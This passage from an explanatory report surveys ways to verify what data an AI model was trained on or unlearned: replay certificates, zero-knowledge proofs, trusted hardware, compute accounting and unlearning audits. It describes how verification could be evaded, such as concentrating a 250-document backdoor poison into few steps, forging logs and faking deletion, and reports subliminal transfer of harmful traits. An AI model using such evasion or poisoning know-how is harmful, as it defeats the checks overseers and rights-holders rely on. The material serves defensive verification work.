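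The developer must commit to the result of a step before learning whether the step will be replayed. The chain of hashes stops the developer from inserting, deleting or editing records later. The replay runs on the same hardware as the original step, so differences between GPU types do not arise. The program also measures the size of the compiled update code, since a developer could otherwise hide training data inside it.

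Hashing billions of weights at every step would be slow, so the program hashes a sketch of them instead. It computes the sketch by multiplying each weight matrix by a fixed random matrix with far fewer columns, which gives a much smaller product. For example, if the sketch of two weights were their sum, changing only one weight would change the sum, so a cheat would have to change both. In general, if the random matrix has l columns, any change to a row of weights that leaves the sketch intact must alter at least l + 1 weights in that row.

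This matters because a replay compares the sketches and the full optimizer state but only one randomly chosen weight. Suppose a developer edits 1% of the weights without changing the sketch or the optimizer state. The proof then guarantees only a 0.01% chance of detecting that step, instead of 1%. Ordinary training on undeclared text would normally change both, so the weakness mainly matters for edits designed to exploit it. Liu and Sharma tried to construct such edits for a model with 100 million parameters. The sketch detected all of them, and the edits that came closest to preserving it had little effect on the model's behaviour.

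To find out whether the developer used a passage, a verifier hashes each window of a fixed number of tokens in the passage and looks for those hashes in the certificate. A match shows that the recorded data included that window. If none of the hashes appears and the certificate is sound, the passage was not in the recorded data in that form. The verifier does not need to see the training data, so an outsider could check that a set of test questions was absent. But the search finds only exact matches, so a developer could change one word in every window, or train on a translation, and pass without falsifying the certificate.

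The system's overhead is low enough for practical use. Training a model with 2.02 billion parameters on two GPUs took at most 1.19 times as long and used at most 1.11 times as much memory. The certificate grows with the run, but a verifier can check it as a stream without storing it.

A certificate can be trusted only if the attestation program ran correctly. In the strict version of the design, a cryptographic proof shows that it did. The fast version, which produced these figures, runs an obfuscated program on a machine that the developer controls. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer cannot imitate the program, extract its code or modify it undetected. A developer that extracted the signing keys could certify a run that never happened. There has been no full security audit. The researchers asked an AI agent, Kimi K3, to produce a false certificate, and it failed after eight hours,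 but it is unknown how likely the agent was to find a weakness if one existed.

The verifier must also count every attempt. Otherwise, a developer caught by a replay could abandon that run and start again. The certificate also doesn't cover the initial weights, so if a developer fine-tunes an existing model, the novel may already have been in that model's training data.

### How many bad steps escape

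If a verifier replays a random fraction p of the steps, and every replay of a bad step exposes it, the probability that k bad steps all escape is:

(1 − p)^k

| Bad steps | All escape if 1% of steps are replayed | All escape if 10% are replayed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% |
| 10 | 90% | 35% |
| 50 | 61% | 0.5% |
| 250 | 8% | almost never |
| 300 | 5% | almost never |

When a verifier replays a fixed fraction of the steps, the chance of catching a developer that cheats depends on the number of bad steps, not the length of the run. Replaying 1% of the steps is therefore likely to catch a developer that cheats throughout training, but it will almost certainly miss one that cheats in a single step.

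Some forms of cheating need very little data. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. They added documents in which a trigger phrase was followed by gibberish, to see if the models would learn to write gibberish after the trigger. The backdoor did not work with 100 such documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens.

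If each of the 250 poisoned documents fell in a different step, replaying 1% of the steps would miss them all 8% of the time. A dishonest developer would have a better chance of escaping detection by packing the documents into fewer steps. They contain about 420,000 tokens, so they would all fit into one of the 491,520-token batches that Choi and colleagues used. However, Souly and colleagues found that models needed more poisoned documents when each batch contained a high proportion of them. They suspect that a model has to take a certain number of successive steps on poisoned data, but they did not establish how many. If 50 steps were enough, the developer would escape detection 61% of the time. Liu and Sharma report near-certain detection of poisoning at the rates known to be effective, but they spread the bad data evenly over the run.

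The novelist has a worse chance of detecting training on her book, which fills about 32 training sequences. If a verifier replayed a random 1% of the steps, the developer would go undetected 72% of the time if it had spread the sequences over 32 steps, and 99% of the time if it had put them all in one batch. To have a 95% chance of catching that one step, the verifier would have to replay 95% of the run.

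Souly and colleagues were mainly concerned with a different culprit, an outsider who plants poisoned documents on the public web. A developer that unknowingly collects these documents will record them honestly, and the record will pass every replay. The lender could then have a complete and accurate training record for a model with a backdoor. The record would become useful once somebody had identified the poisoned documents, because the lender could search it to see whether the model had trained on them.

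### Runs that nobody declared

Even a complete and truthful record covers only one training run. A developer could secretly train another model on the novel, have that model write summaries and paraphrases, and list those as training data for the declared run. To rule this out, a verifier needs to know what the developer's other chips were used for.

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes a system in which firmware on each AI chip occasionally saves a snapshot of the weights in its memory. The developer would keep training transcripts that account for every snapshot, and inspectors would check a random sample of chips. Governments would track chips from the factory onwards so that nobody can secretly stockpile them. Shavit acknowledges that hundreds of thousands of chips already sold may lack the necessary security features, and that the system would not cover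 small training runs or consumer GPUs.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes retrofitting existing data centres with power meters and other sensors. The verifier estimates how much computation the chips performed and checks that the declared work adds up to the same total. A developer could hide a secret run by exaggerating the declared ones, for example by declaring the same job twice or by submitting code full of calculations that it never carried out. The researchers consider the second trick the hardest to counter. Much of the equipment does not exist yet. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews need no new technology, but they depend on how many people know about the secret run and how loyal they are.

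Such accounts are also too coarse to reveal small runs. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) gives a formula for auditing the customers of cloud providers:

computation = peak speed × utilisation × active time × number of chips

Suppose a company runs 10,000 chips, each with a peak speed of 10^15 operations per second, for 90 days at 40% utilisation. The total is about 3.1 × 10^25 operations. If the estimate could be wrong by 5%, about 1.6 × 10^24 operations might be unaccounted for. Training usually takes about six operations per parameter per token, so that is enough to train a seven-billion-parameter model on two trillion tokens 18 times. Training the same model on one novel of 130,000 tokens would take one of these chips about 14 seconds.

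*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) presents a design for a device that hashes all data entering or leaving a data centre. An auditor can later pick hashes at random and require the operator to produce the matching data and show which declared job it came from. If the operator misreported 0.1% of the records, 3,200 random challenges would reveal this with 96% probability. The device should make it hard to get the results of a secret training run out of the data centre, though it would not stop the run itself. The site also needs physical monitoring, since someone could otherwise carry the weights out on a drive. Cankaya and colleagues do not address data centres that the verifier doesn't know about.

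Finding hidden chips may be the hardest part. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reviewed eight proposals for international agreements and concluded that enforcement would fail there first. Satellites can usually spot a data centre with the equivalent of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips by its cooling equipment. But one with 1,000 has the same kind of coolers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. Power records help little, because electricity use alone does not distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate simulation (*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, 2026).

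Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that an owner who actively hides a site could conceal even a facility with 10,000 to 100,000 chips. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips in existence to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. At the speeds assumed above, 1,000 of those chips could train the seven-billion-parameter model about 37 times in 90 days.

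## Cryptographic and hardware proofs that data was excluded

A verifier who replays training has to see the data and weights, and if they replay only a sample of the steps, they will usually miss a single bad step. A zero-knowledge proof, which convinces a verifier that a statement is true without revealing anything else, can cover every training step while keeping the data and weights secret.

### Proving that the listed data produced the weights

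Melissaris, Polychroniadou and colleagues (2026), in *ZKBoost*, define such a proof for models built from decision trees, and the same definition works for neural networks. The developer publishes a commitment to its dataset D and another to its model M. It then proves that it knows a D and an M that match the two commitments and satisfy:

M = Train(D)

To prove this, the developer writes training as a long list of equations, called constraints. Suppose a model has a single weight w, predicts wx for an input x, and should have predicted y. With the squared error ½(wx − y)² and a step size of ¼, one training step becomes:

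- a = wx
- e = a − y
- g = ex
- 4w′ = 4w − g

If w = 3, x = 2 and y = 4, then a = 6, e = 2, g = 4 and the new weight w′ is 2. The last equation has a factor of four to avoid fractions, because proof systems work with whole numbers modulo a large prime. The developer commits to all these values, proves that they satisfy the constraints, and uses w′ as the starting weight for the next step.

Checking every equation separately would take as long as training, so the verifier uses random checks instead. Suppose the developer claims that AB = C for three large matrices. The verifier can pick a random vector r and check that A(Br) = Cr, which takes far less work than multiplying A by B. If C is wrong and each entry of r is one of about 2^256 possible numbers, the check passes with probability about 2^−256. Many proof systems for neural networks use a related method, sumcheck, which also works on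 committed values that the verifier cannot see.

The mathematics behind these proofs is very reliable, but the code may not be. The proofs use arithmetic modulo a prime, in which numbers wrap around, so that 100 + 2 = 1 modulo 101. Melissaris and colleagues show that a dishonest developer could use this to pass off a model that training never produced, unless the proof also checks that every value stays in range. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026), in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*, found a simpler gap in a public version of zkLLM, a system for proving a language model's outputs. When they altered the weights, the proofs still passed, because the code did not tie the weights to the claim.

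### Proving that an item is not on the list

Suppose a developer has eight training documents. It hashes each one and sorts the results. Real hashes have up to 78 digits, but four are enough here:

0412, 1986, 3391, 5108, 5533, 7024, 8150, 9467

Before training, the developer arranges this list in a Merkle tree and publishes the top hash. The novelist's chapter has the hash 5270. To show that it is absent:

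1. The developer reveals the fourth and fifth entries, 5108 and 5533.
2. For each entry, it supplies the three other hashes needed to recompute the top of the tree.
3. The verifier recomputes the top hash from each entry and compares it with the published one.
4. The verifier checks that the two positions are adjacent and that 5270 lies between 5108 and 5533.

If 5270 were on the list, it would be between these two entries, but they are adjacent. For a list of a billion documents, each entry needs about 30 other hashes, so the proof takes about two kilobytes. The developer must also prove that the list is sorted, since otherwise the developer could hide 5270 at the end. To avoid revealing the neighbouring hashes, the developer can put all these checks inside a zero-knowledge proof.

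*PoT* (Sun and Zhang, 2023) measures similar proofs of presence and absence on CIFAR-10, whose training set has 50,000 small images. Verifying that 1,000 other images were absent took 53 milliseconds and about 230 kilobytes of hashes. The paper also outlines a proof of training but does not measure its performance.

The two proofs must refer to the same data. *Verifiable Data Provenance in Machine Learning Training* (Sharma, 2026) combines them for linear and logistic regression. In the thesis's main example, a bank suspects that a company has trained a model on stolen customer records. Proving one training step took up to about three seconds, and checking a record against the bank's list added 4.5 milliseconds. But the protocol uses two kinds of commitment and does not prove that both contain the same data, so a dishonest developer could train on one dataset and check a different one against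 the bank's list. Sharma calls closing this gap the highest priority for future work.

Forged training logs are also a threat. Kong and colleagues describe how a developer could prove in zero knowledge that a record is absent from a substitute dataset and that the training log for that dataset is correct. If the proof tolerates small numerical errors, the log could be a forgery like the ones they built. Secrecy makes this worse because the verifier cannot inspect the batches for near-copies of the disputed record. As with replay, forgery is much harder if the developer commits to the data before training and a random seed determines the batches.

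### What the proofs cost

*Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues, 2024) introduced Kaizen, which proves each training step and combines the proofs into one. The final proof takes about a tenth of a second to check, however many steps it covers. *zkDL* (2023) also proves full training steps. Later systems reduce the work by proving only LoRA fine-tuning, which freezes the original weights and trains a small number of added ones. They include the system in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (Akgül, Borg and colleagues, 2025) and VeriLoRA, which Xia and colleagues review and test. *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proves something different, as explained below the table.

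| System | Date | Parameters | What it proves | Proving time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kaizen | February 2024 | 10 million | one full training step | 22 minutes |
| zkDL | 2025 version | 10 million | one full training step | under 1 second |
| Verifiable Fine-Tuning | October 2025 | not reported | one LoRA step | 17 to 31 seconds |
| VeriLoRA | 2026 | 3 to 13 billion | one LoRA step | 122 to 249 seconds |
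| zkLLMPoT | October 2026 | up to 13 billion | one evaluation of finished weights | 131 seconds for the largest |

The times are not directly comparable because the networks, batches and hardware differ. The zkDL figure comes from Liu and Sharma, who still consider such methods too slow for practical use. At Kaizen's speed, proving a run of 100,000 steps would take more than four years.

With zkLLMPoT, the developer commits to a finished model, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves the model's loss on that text. Despite its name, the method does not show which data produced the weights. The novelist could use the proven loss in a membership test without access to the weights, but the proof would not increase the test's statistical power.

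VeriLoRA is the largest of these systems that proves actual training steps. When Xia and colleagues ran it on a seven-billion-parameter model, proving one step on 2,048 tokens took 253 seconds, about 11,000 times as long as the step itself. Proving 1,000 steps would take about 70 hours on one graphics processor, which a developer might accept for a small fine-tuning job. But like the certificates of Liu and Sharma, the proof would not cover the original model's training data.

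Proofs are slow partly because they often use 256-bit numbers where training uses 16-bit ones, and because they must account for every intermediate value. Xia and colleagues report that proving one LoRA step for a seven-billion-parameter model uses about 2.9 terabytes of GPU memory in total. The proof fits on one GPU only because their system handles one layer at a time.

### How far this is from a frontier model

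*Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* (Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang, 2026) cites an estimate that existing methods would multiply the cost of training by about 500,000. At that rate, proving a $100 million training run would cost $50 trillion.

A cheaper design has been proposed, but nobody has built it. During training, the developer would commit to intermediate results, and devices on the data centre's network would record hashes of the traffic between machines. An auditor would later pick training steps at random, and the developer would rerun each one and prove in zero knowledge that randomly chosen numbers from it were correct. Its designers estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of training a 405-billion-parameter model, and that a working prototype would take about three years.

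The saving comes from sampling. An auditor who checked 4,605 numbers would almost certainly notice if 1% of the results were wrong, but would have only a 37% chance of noticing if 0.01% were wrong. The auditor would also miss any bad step it did not select, so the novelist would have about the same odds as with random replay.

The design also does not yet cover reinforcement learning or mixture-of-experts models, which use only part of their network for each token. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say the riskiest task is proving that gradients were calculated correctly for a model with at least a million parameters. Kaizen has done this for a larger model, but in whole-number arithmetic. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues' design must reproduce the floating-point arithmetic of graphics processors.

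### Signed statements from trusted hardware

A chip can vouch for a computation much more cheaply. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, describe trusted execution environments, isolated parts of a chip that can certify which program produced an output. A developer could use one as follows:

1. The chip hashes the training program and runs it in memory that the rest of the machine should be unable to read or change.
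2. The program hashes the data, checks that the disputed work is absent, trains the model and hashes the resulting weights.
3. The chip signs a statement containing these hashes, using a secret key that its maker has certified.
4. The verifier checks the signature and confirms that the program's hash matches code it has inspected.

Trusted hardware can run the computation at close to normal speed because the chip does not have to prove each multiplication. Xia and colleagues describe a fine-tuning system that commits to intermediate results and later reruns a sample of them in trusted hardware. This added 11% to 36% to training time, whereas VeriLoRA increases it by a factor of thousands. Sampling can miss a few bad steps, and running the whole job in trusted hardware would avoid this problem.

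The verifier has to trust the chip maker, the secrecy of the signing key and the isolation of the memory. Companies often use this technology to protect their data from a cloud provider, but here the developer, who has a motive to cheat, may own the machine and would then have unlimited physical access to it. Researchers have repeatedly broken the protection of such chips by tampering with the hardware or by using side channels, such as timing and power use, that leak information about a computation. Anyone who extracts a signing key can sign a statement about training that never happened, and the verifier cannot tell it from a genuine one.

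A court hearing a copyright claim might reasonably accept these risks, especially if an independent company runs the machines, but rival governments probably would not. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that only a handful of companies make suitable chips, and they expect hardware designed for verification to take six to ten years. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* instead proposes rerunning a sample of the work in facilities with no outside network connection, with zero-knowledge proofs as an alternative once they mature.

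### What counts as the same work

The proof of absence in the worked example shows only that one exact hash is not on the list. Changing a single comma in the chapter would produce a different hash. The developer may also have cut the book into training sequences that start and end mid-sentence, so a hash of the whole chapter would match nothing even if every word were in the training data.

The developer can fix the second problem by hashing short windows of text, as Liu and Sharma's certificates do. For two trillion tokens, hashing a 50-token window starting at every position produces about two trillion hashes, or 64 terabytes at 32 bytes each. Like those certificates, this method would still miss reworded or translated text.

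Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues suggest proving a claim about content instead. The developer would run a public classifier on randomly sampled training documents and prove that it flagged less than a stated fraction of them. This suits claims such as "less than 0.1% of the data concerns virology" better than claims about one novel. Even if the classifier flagged none of a million sampled documents, a collection of two billion could still contain about 6,000 that it would flag, by the rule of three.

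Running the classifier on every document would remove the sampling error but not the classifier's own mistakes. A proof can establish that the classifier flagged nothing, but researchers still have to measure how well it recognises a reworded novel. A dishonest developer could also test its paraphrases against the public classifier in advance and keep only those that pass.

A developer that promised to train on nothing derived from a famous novel would have to remove the reviews, encyclopedia articles and fan pages that describe its plot. A narrower claim, such as "no passage of 50 or more tokens from this edition", is easier to prove but leaves out much of what the novelist may care about.

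### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An undeclared model (the teacher) that trained on the novel can also pass content to the declared model (the student) if the developer lists the teacher's outputs as training data for the student. In some cases, inspecting those outputs would not reveal what the student learns from them.

Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues demonstrated this in *Subliminal Learning*, a July 2025 paper. They instructed GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, to love owls and then asked it to continue lists of numbers. They kept only answers that consisted entirely of numbers in the required format, and fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on 10,000 of them. When asked for its favourite animal, the original model chose owls about 12% of the time, and the fine-tuned copy more than 60%. Numbers generated without the owl instruction had no such effect.

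The same thing happened with a more worrying trait. The researchers fine-tuned a teacher on insecure code, which made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. They then had it generate numbers and removed those with negative associations, such as 666. Students trained on the remaining numbers gave harmful answers to ordinary questions nearly 10% of the time, compared with less than 1% for students of normal teachers.

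The effect mostly disappeared when the teacher and student came from different base models. A short calculation suggests why. Let θ be their shared starting weights and θ + εΔ the teacher's weights, where ε is small. On any input, the two models' outputs differ by about εJΔ, where J is the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the weights. If the student takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference, its weights change by an amount proportional to JᵀJΔ. The component of this change in the teacher's direction is proportional to:

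ΔᵀJᵀJΔ = |JΔ|²

This cannot be negative, so, to a first approximation, imitating the teacher on any input, including lists of numbers, never moves the student away from the teacher. The researchers prove a more general version.

These experiments transferred preferences and behaviour, but they do not show that a student could learn the text of a novel from number lists. They matter more to the lender, who might otherwise treat a clean list of training data as evidence of clean behaviour. If that list includes another model's outputs, the lender needs to know which model produced them and whether it shares a base model with the student. An exclusion claim would also have to cover the teacher's training data, and that of any model whose outputs the teacher was trained on.

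### Whether the deployed model is the committed one

The lender can check that it has the right model by hashing the downloaded weights and comparing the result with the hash in the proof. The novelist sees only a chatbot's answers, so she can't run this check, and the company could prove that one model never trained on her book while serving customers with another.

To rule this out, the company would have to prove that each answer came from the committed weights. Xia and colleagues report that zkLLM takes up to 15 minutes to prove that a 13-billion-parameter model processed 2,048 tokens correctly. A company called Attestable reports a much higher speed, 53 tokens per second for the 31-billion-parameter Gemma 4, but Xia and colleagues did not test its system. Trusted hardware could instead sign each answer together with a hash of the weights, under the same assumptions as for training.

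Proving only a sample of answers would take less computation. The company would first commit to the computation behind every answer, and the verifier would then choose at random which answers the company must prove. If a fifth of the answers came from a different model, checking 20 of them this way would have about a 99% chance of exposing it.

Even a chatbot that always uses the committed weights can quote the novel if its search tool finds a pirated copy online and adds the text to the prompt. The proof of exclusion would still be correct, because it covers only the data used in training.

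## Checking that a deletion request was carried out

Suppose an OkCupid user asks Clarifai to delete her photo, and the company wants to keep the face-recognition model it trained on that photo. Deleting the stored file does not change the model's weights. *Memory Undone* (2026) therefore separates erasure, which removes stored records, from unlearning, which removes or limits their influence on a model. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right to erasure in some circumstances, but Gulati and Wunder (2026) point out in *Deletion You Can Check* that it does not define how to test a trained model for the erased data's remaining influence.

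### Retraining and its approximations

Let D be the training set, F the part that the provider must delete, and A the training procedure, including its randomness. Exact unlearning produces a model w′ with the same probability distribution as a model trained from scratch on the remaining data:

w′ ~ A(D without F)

The provider can carry out a deletion request by retraining the whole model, or only the affected part if it planned ahead. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (Xue, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method called SISA, in which the provider splits the data into parts called shards, trains a small model on each and combines the models. To delete a photo, it retrains only the model whose shard contained it. With 20 equal shards, that takes about 5% of the original work. But if one user's 100 photos were scattered at random, they would fall in almost every shard, so the provider should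 keep each user's photos in the same shard.

Approximate unlearning adjusts the existing weights so that the model resembles one retrained without the deleted data. One method, amnesiac unlearning, records the weight changes each item causes and later subtracts them. Another, gradient ascent, reverses the usual training step to raise the loss on the deleted data. Providers often combine gradient ascent with ordinary training on the retained data to limit the damage to the model's other abilities.

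A small example shows why subtraction is only approximate. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0 and moves halfway towards each training number. Training on 4 moves the weight to 2, and training on 2 then leaves it there. Subtracting the change caused by the 4 returns the weight to 0, but a model trained only on the 2 would have a weight of 1. The subtraction does not correct for the 4's effect on the later step.

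### The missing retrained model

A retrained model is the usual standard because it never used the deleted data, so it shows how a model without that data behaves. Some researchers make the comparison precise with a definition adapted from differential privacy. For any set S of possible models, they require:

P(unlearned model ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(retrained model ∈ S) + δ

The same must hold with the two models swapped. Alkhatib and colleagues note that proofs of this property mainly cover restricted cases, such as linear models.

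A verifier rarely has a retrained model to compare with. Retraining a large model is expensive, outsiders lack the data, and the provider may no longer have all of it. A provider that did retrain could just deploy the new model. Gulati and Wunder suggest retraining in a few representative cases to find out whether a test works, then using that test to judge cheaper unlearning methods.

Unlearning also creates an incentive to keep data, because most methods need a copy of the records they are meant to remove. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) argues that keeping this copy prolongs the privacy risk.

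### Membership tests before and after

A simple check is to run a membership test on the record before and after the deletion. If the test could not detect the record in the original model, failing to detect it afterwards is little evidence that the deletion worked. The results of Banaei and colleagues suggest that, even before deletion, the test is likely to miss a document that the provider used only once in the main training run.

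Fine-tuning on a small dataset can leave a stronger trace. Gulati and Wunder fine-tuned two language models, with about 1 and 1.5 billion parameters, on 1,000 texts and then tried to remove 200 of them. They divided each text's loss by its loss under the base model and measured how well this score separated the deleted texts from texts not used for fine-tuning. They counted an AUC between 0.45 and 0.55, close to guessing, as a pass.

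Gulati and Wunder first tried the test on models retrained without the 200 texts. With abstracts of scientific papers, the AUC was about 0.47 for both models. With books, it was 0.12 for one and 0.26 for the other, so the test would have rejected a provider that had retrained honestly. This was probably because the comparison books came from a different population. When they replaced those books with unused ones from the same collection, the 0.26 rose to 0.52, but they made this correction after seeing the results and tried it on only one model.

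A model can also pass because unlearning has removed much of its general ability along with the deleted texts. Four of the seven strengths of gradient ascent tried on the abstracts gave an average AUC in the passing range. But the model's perplexity (e raised to the power of the loss, so lower is better) was at least 12 times higher on texts it was supposed to retain.

They therefore required each model to meet all of these conditions:

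- Its AUC is in the passing range.
- Its loss on the deleted texts rises at least half as much as it does under retraining, while its loss on retained texts changes by at most a fifth of that amount.
- Its perplexity on retained and unseen texts rises by no more than 10%.

On the abstracts, retraining passed in all three runs, but none of the settings tested for three approximate methods did. Other settings might pass, and Gulati and Wunder did not test larger models.

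An auditor with the versions of a model from before and after the deletion can also look for records whose loss changed unusually between them. After exact retraining, this comparison separated deleted from retained records with an AUC above 0.99. But if there were 100 retained records for every deleted one, many of the flagged records would be false alarms. An insider could use the same comparison to learn which people had asked for deletion.

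Tiwary, Srivastava and Prathosh (2026), in *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap*, propose that providers use such a comparison as evidence for users. They average the following difference over the tokens of a response:

gap = log p(original model) − log p(unlearned model)

The gap should be large for the deleted data and near zero for the retained data. None of the eleven unlearning methods tested produced this evidence while also forgetting the data, keeping the model's other knowledge and hiding the deletion from outsiders. The proposed remedy is to train the model to widen the gap where necessary. The original model then drafts each answer, and the system rejects drafts with a large gap.

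This gives the user weak evidence of deletion, because the provider calculates the gap itself and can train the model specifically to produce it. The original model, with everything it learned from the user's data, also remains in service.

### Markers that should stop working

A user can make a stronger test by marking her data before the provider trains on it. Suppose she uploads pictures to a service that sorts images into ten categories. She adds a small pattern to some of them and labels those as boats, which plants a backdoor in the model so that it classifies any picture with the pattern as a boat. After the provider claims to have deleted her pictures, she submits new ones with the pattern and checks whether the model still classifies them as boats.

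In this invented example, the pattern works 90% of the time if the model keeps her data and 10% of the time if it does not. She submits 20 pictures and concludes that the data remains if the model labels at least half of them as boats. If the results are independent, the chance of an error in either direction is below one in 100,000. She can also confirm that the marker works before she requests deletion, which directly measures the test's power.

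Data owners can also mark text. In *WaterDrum* (Xue et al., 2025), the owner watermarks her texts with a secret key. A model trained on them produces outputs containing a signal she can detect with the key, and this signal should disappear after unlearning. *SMS* (2025) similarly embeds a seed in individual samples and checks whether it disappears.

A marker's disappearance does not show that the rest of the data has gone, because a provider that recognised the marker could train the model to ignore it. Users also have to add markers before training, which the OkCupid users could not do because nobody had told them about the transfer. *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) shows that a dishonest provider can pass output-based checks, including marker tests, and even a replay of its retraining log, while keeping the information it claims to have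 removed.

### Looking inside the model

A model may stop giving an answer while its weights still contain the information. *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a case in which a model appeared to have unlearned all the targeted postcodes, but the researchers recovered nearly all of them.

Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, looked for such information in language models' activations. They trained a linear probe, a simple classifier, to identify the deleted texts from the activations, and it still could after each of the main unlearning methods they tried. They then estimated how much of this information the original and unlearned models shared. Unlearned models that shared more of it with the original tended to be more vulnerable to attacks that reconstruct the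 deleted data.

A probe can also succeed because the deleted texts differ in subject from the others, so its results need to be compared with those from a model retrained without the deleted texts. *Gradient Concentration, Not Weight Saliency, Explains Representation-Level Class Unlearning* (2026) illustrates this problem using image classifiers. After unlearning, models trained on CIFAR-10 never identified the deleted category, but the category was easy to recover from their internal features. On CIFAR-100, which has many similar categories, some recovery was possible even from a model retrained without the deleted category.

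In November 2026, Zhou, Zhu and Liu (2026), in *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning*, presented a verifier that compares activations before and after unlearning:

1. Run the deleted images and a matched set of retained images through both models.
2. For each image, measure how far the pattern of active neurons changed, how far the activations moved, whether the image has the same nearest neighbours, and how well similar images still surround it.
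3. Compare the changes for deleted and retained images, to allow for changes that affect the whole model.
4. Shuffle the labels "deleted" and "retained" many times to see how large a difference chance would produce.
5. Accept the claim if at least two of the four measures together show a larger effect than chance would explain.

In tests on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and FaceScrub (a set of photos for identifying people), the verification method correctly accepted 98.9% of deletions of a whole category or person and 94.9% of deletions of individual images. These figures are averages over two exact and four approximate unlearning methods. The verification method also rejected more than 99% of attempts to fake unlearning by changing only the outputs.

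Partial deletion is harder to catch. On CIFAR-10, Zhou and colleagues had the provider remove only some of the requested images:

| Share of the request carried out | Accepted, whole category | Accepted, individual images |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.6% | 0.4% |
| 25% | 7% | 4% |
| 75% | 84% | 65% |
| 100% | 99.6% | 96% |

A provider that kept a quarter of the individual images would therefore pass about two-thirds of the time. The verifier also accepted about 7% of updates that trained the model further on the individual images instead of removing them.

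The headline accuracies measure how well the verifier recognises that somebody ran an unlearning method, not whether the method removed all the data's influence. SCRUB, one of the approximate methods that counted as genuine unlearning, failed Gulati and Wunder's combined test on a language model.

The verifier needs the original model, the new model and software that accurately reports their activations, but does not need to read the weights. If Clarifai has deleted its original models, as it says, nobody can now compare their activations with those of the new models.

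Zhou and colleagues leave generative models to future work. Their verifier reached 97.8% and 93.3% on a transformer that classifies images, so the transformer design is probably not the main obstacle. The size of the request may matter more. Their main tests on individual images removed 10% of the training data, whereas a novel is a tiny part of a language model's corpus and leaves only a faint trace. Retained texts that closely match the novel would also be hard to find. The method therefore seems more likely to work for a large deletion from a fine-tuning set than for one person's records in the main training data.

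### Proving that the update ran

Cryptography can show that the provider carried out an agreed procedure, without relying on how the model behaves. Eisenhofer, Riepel and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning*, present a protocol that follows a model through repeated additions and deletions:

1. The provider and users agree on the procedures for starting, training and unlearning.
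2. The provider commits to the starting model, an empty list of training records and an empty list of deleted records, and proves that it set up the model correctly.
3. When users add data, the provider trains the model, publishes new commitments and proves that it followed the training procedure. The proof also shows that no record appears on both lists.
4. When a user requests deletion, the provider moves the record's hash to the deletion list, runs the unlearning procedure and proves that it did both.
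5. The user receives a proof that her record is on the deletion list. Since the lists cannot overlap, the record is not on the training list.
6. Users or an auditor check every later update. The provider can add to the deletion list but never remove anything from it, so it cannot quietly put the record back.

A proof of the deletion step alone would not show how the provider made the model it started with, so the proof should also cover the original training.

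Eisenhofer and colleagues used tiny models in their experiments: linear regression, logistic regression, and neural networks with two and four hidden neurons, all trained on 100 data points with ten features each. Proving the training took from about 4.5 minutes for linear regression to 24 minutes for the larger network. For linear regression, proving the deletion of ten points took about five minutes with retraining, 2.3 minutes with amnesiac unlearning, and under a minute with gradient ascent.

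Proofs that take less computation establish less. If the parties agree on amnesiac unlearning, the proof shows that the provider subtracted the recorded changes, but the deleted data's indirect influence remains. Later systems make a similar trade-off. *zkUnlearner* leaves approximate unlearning to future work, while *ZK-APEX* (2025) proves approximate unlearning for personalised models because its designers consider proofs of full retraining impractical.

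Proofs of retraining may be feasible for small fine-tuning jobs. Gulati and Wunder's retraining took about 150 steps. Proving that number of steps would take about ten hours at the speed Xia and colleagues measured for LoRA fine-tuning, though they used a larger model and smaller batches.

Eisenhofer and colleagues' protocol attaches a user's identifier to each item, so the same photo uploaded by somebody else would count as a different record and could stay in the training set. The user needs separate evidence that the provider serves the updated model and has not kept the old one.

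### Whether to judge the data or the outputs

These checks test whether the data's influence is gone, but removing that influence may not prevent the harm that led to the request. In their October 2026 position paper, Alkhatib and colleagues compare a model that never trained on a person's data but may reveal her private information with one that did train on it but is guaranteed not to reveal it. They prefer the second, and argue that researchers should judge unlearning by what a model outputs.

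One argument is that even a retrained model can infer deleted content from what remains. A language model that has unlearned the Harry Potter novels can still work out much of the story from sources such as Wikipedia. In an experiment with image classifiers, retraining without some images cut accuracy on them from 84% to 33%. But when the classifiers gave a set of likely labels instead of a single answer, the set still contained the correct label about as often as before retraining.

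They also argue that similar weights do not guarantee similar behaviour. In five image classifiers, changing the signs of some weights reduced accuracy by between 12 and 82 percentage points, although the weights as a whole moved by at most 2%. A proof that an unlearned model's weights are close to a retrained model's may therefore reveal little about how the unlearned model behaves.

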